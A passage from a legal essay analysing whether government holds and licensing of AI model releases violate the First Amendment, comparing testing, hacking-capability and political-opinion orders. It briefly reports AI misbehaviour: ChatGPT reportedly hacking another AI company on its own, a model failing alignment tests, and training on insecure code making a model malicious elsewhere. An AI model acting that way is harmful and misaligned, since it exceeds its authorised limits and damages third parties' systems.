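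Özden argues that Anthropic expresses itself both in writing the constitution and in training a model on it. Training involves many human judgements, such as whether the model refuses too many requests or has become too preachy. On this view, the weights are a finished work that carries Anthropic's values, much as Lorie Smith's wedding websites would have carried hers. The government therefore could not order Anthropic to train a model with different values, just as Colorado could not order Smith to celebrate a marriage she opposed. Özden does not need to show that each answer is Anthropic's speech, because the compelled expression happens earlier, during the writing and training.

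The argument is a serious objection to an order to retrain a model, but it doesn't apply as easily to a hold. A developer under a hold can keep its constitution and continue to publish it. To challenge the hold on this ground, the developer would have to claim that the model itself expresses the constitution's values and that the government has stopped it from circulating that expression. Some of a model's refusals do reflect the constitution. Özden cites researchers who found that one Claude model broke its constitution in only 2 per cent of adversarial tests. But someone who uses Claude to fix a spreadsheet isn't reading Anthropic's views on ethics, which remain available in the constitution.

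Özden also suggests where the line might fall, using the example of a company whose robot bodyguards kill innocent people. He would apply strict scrutiny to a law against training an AI to kill, because it would target the values the company puts into its model. A law that forbade robots to kill would leave the company several ways to comply, including a physical lock or a software filter. If retraining the model's values were the only way to satisfy a neutral law, he would apply the *O'Brien* test. By the same logic, the constitution argument is weak against a hold that the developer can end by adding a filter, and much stronger against one that officials will lift only when the model expresses different values.

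### Does release need explaining?

Roberts held in FAIR that turning recruiters away was not inherently expressive, because an observer needed the law school's explanation to see any message in it. This test determines only whether conduct conveys a message without explanation. That makes it narrower than it seems, though courts will be tempted to apply it to AI releases.

The test works well when a company withholds a model. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Without that explanation, outsiders could have blamed the delay on costs or a chip shortage. Withholding the model needed as much explanation as a law school's decision to send military recruiters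 to another part of campus. If a law required OpenAI to release a finished model, the company could not defeat it just by calling its refusal a protest.

A hold produces the opposite dispute, because the developer wants to release the model and claims that releasing it is expressive. If the developer means that the release is symbolic, the test still weighs against the claim. A company might post its weights to show its belief in open science, but someone who saw only the download page could equally suppose that it wanted customers or to hurt a rival. Explaining its motive wouldn't help the company, because, as Roberts said of the tax protester, people can't turn conduct into speech by talking about it.

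But the developer may mean that the model or its answers are already speech, and that release is how it distributes them. The FAIR test, which asks whether conduct would convey a message without an explanation, doesn't apply to that claim. It wouldn't apply to selling a novel either, because the novel is already speech and selling it is how the author reaches readers. A government that wins on symbolic conduct therefore still has to answer the arguments about weights, outputs and users.

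### Prior restraint and licensing

If a court treats release as speech, a hold is a prior restraint, an official order that forbids speech before it happens. American courts are more hostile to prior restraints than to punishment after speech, because the public never gets to hear what the government suppressed.

The best-known example is *New York Times v. United States* (1971), in which the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret government history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote in a concurring opinion that he could not say publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. The government met that standard once, in 1979, when a federal judge in Wisconsin barred a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after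 a newspaper published similar information.

Mark and Scher warn that an outright ban on developing AI could face this standard, and they doubt that speculative risks would meet it. In September 2025, they thought AI had not yet shown its destructive power as the atomic bomb had. Governments have more evidence now. Swenson notes that in July 2026 OpenAI's ChatGPT hacked into another AI company on its own. But an injunction against every future model from five companies would still be very hard to defend as a prior restraint, because nobody can show that a model that doesn't exist yet will surely do irreparable damage.

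A licensing scheme has better prospects because the developer can apply and get an answer. The basic rules come from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), in which a Baltimore cinema manager showed a film without first submitting it to the state's censors. The Supreme Court struck down the scheme because an exhibitor whose film the censors rejected had to go to court himself and might wait a long time for a ruling. From *Freedman* and later cases, Mark and Scher derive four safeguards:

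- clear standards for granting or refusing a licence
- a prompt decision
- review by a court
- a burden on the government to justify a refusal.

The requirements are looser when a permit rule does not depend on content. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), which concerned permits for large gatherings in public parks, the Court did not require the full *Freedman* procedure, but it still expected standards definite enough for a court to enforce.

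The June letter to Anthropic would have been hard to defend under either case. Rozenshtein calls it "standardless". According to Harvard Law Review, the letter was secret and came without warning, and it covered foreign nationals from all countries even though the rule it cited was about military-intelligence users in certain countries. The *Bernstein* panel had objected to the 1990s version of the same export regulations because they gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadlines and did not allow proper court review.

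EFF also objected that Commerce had singled out Anthropic while other companies with similar models faced only a voluntary testing scheme. It argues that an earlier set of federal sanctions, which a court had already blocked, was retaliation for Anthropic's public refusal to drop its limits on military use. If officials had imposed the June hold for the same reason, it would have been unconstitutional even if releasing a model is pure conduct, because the government may not use its regulatory power to punish speech.

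Drafting a proper licence is harder than listing the safeguards. Days before the June letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a power to block models if independent assessors find that they present "unacceptable risks", with protection against political favouritism (quoted by Rozenshtein). A statute that did not define "unacceptable" would not give officials a clear standard. But more precise standards take time. Mark and Scher calculate that a major federal rule can need up to 90 days of White House review, another 30 to 60 days for public comment, and then up to 90 more days of review. By then, newer models may have made the standards outdated. Congress could shorten the process by exempting AI licensing rules from parts of it.

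The law also needs to specify what happens when the agency misses its deadline. If approval is automatic, a developer may release a dangerous model because the evaluators were busy. If the hold continues, the agency can suppress a model by doing nothing, which is the defect the Court found in *Freedman*. The safest rule is probably to require the agency to go to court when it wants more time.

Vagle advises building First Amendment protections into any licensing scheme for weights, even though nobody knows whether weights are speech. The advice makes sense for hosted models too. Clear standards and court review are a fairly small burden for a careful agency, and a government that leaves them out makes the whole scheme depend on an unsettled question.

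### Three orders compared

How the First Amendment applies also depends on why the government is holding the model back. Suppose an agency could give a developer any of these orders about a hosted chatbot:

1. Do not offer the model to the public until you have run our network-attack exercises and filed the results.
2. Do not offer the model to the public while it can take over more than half of the networks in those exercises with its safeguards on.
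3. Do not offer the model to the public until it stops telling users that the government's economic policy has failed.

The testing order is the easiest to defend. It ends when the developer finishes the testing, whatever the score, so officials can't use it to suppress an answer they dislike. The order is ordinary product regulation if release is conduct. If release is speech, it resembles the park permits in *Thomas*, because it delays every model in the same way regardless of its output. The main danger is that an agency could insist on watching the exercises, never send anyone, and keep the model off the market indefinitely. The order therefore needs a deadline.

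The hacking order depends on what the model can do. A government would cite *Corley* and argue that its concern is the model's ability to break into computers, which an agent does by sending commands. Mark and Scher still see a real chance that a court would call such rules content-based, because safety tests examine text. That risk is greater for a hold based on biological weapons, where the dangerous output is instructions for a person to read. Mark and Scher accept that those instructions would still be speech.

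*Chiles* would only partly help the government. Breaking into a network is a crime, so some of the model's output would be integral to unlawful conduct. But many customers would use the same ability to protect their own systems. EFF cites security experts who complained that the June restrictions kept defenders from the best tools for finding and fixing flaws. New York had the same difficulty with rent-setting software, which landlords could use without fixing prices.

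The hacking order would still have a good chance of surviving. It favours no opinion, so it belongs in the category that Justice Kagan suggested treating more leniently. Preventing attacks on computer networks is plainly a substantial interest under intermediate review. Mark and Scher think that even under strict scrutiny the government could rely on *Humanitarian Law Project*, where it did not have to prove that the terrorist groups were planning an imminent attack.

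The developer's best reply would be that a narrower order is enough, such as one that lets vetted security teams use the model. That is realistic for a hosted service, where the developer decides who gets an account. It would not work for published weights, so a complete ban on publishing them is easier to justify than a complete ban on the service.

The opinion order is the only one that plainly resembles *Hurley* and *303 Creative*. Massachusetts wanted to add a message to a parade, and Colorado wanted Smith to create one. Here the agency wants to remove a message, and it uses access to the market as leverage. The order is phrased as a rule about release, but Colorado's ban on conversion therapy was phrased as a rule about treatment, and the Supreme Court looked at how that law affected what the counsellor said. *FAIR* would not help the government, because its only objection is to the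 content of the model's output.

The developer could win even if the answers are not its own speech. Its users have a right to receive political opinions, and *Lamont* shows that officials may not withhold those opinions because they dislike them. If the developer has written down how its model should discuss politics, it can also point to a human choice that the order would override. The Lawfare essay, which otherwise defends safety holds, agrees that courts would strike down a law forbidding AI systems to criticise the government. Mark and Scher describe the effect of such a rule on DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model that changed the subject when users asked about the Tiananmen Square protests.

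Complying with the hacking order could also change the opinions a model expresses. Mark and Scher cite research in which training a model to write insecure code made it malicious in unrelated conversations, and other work suggesting that safety training can increase political bias. Training a model not to attack networks might therefore change its responses about politics. That change would be incidental in much the same sense as the speech in FAIR, because the order did not require it. The developer would have a much stronger claim if officials noticed the change, liked it and refused to lift the hold on a version without it.
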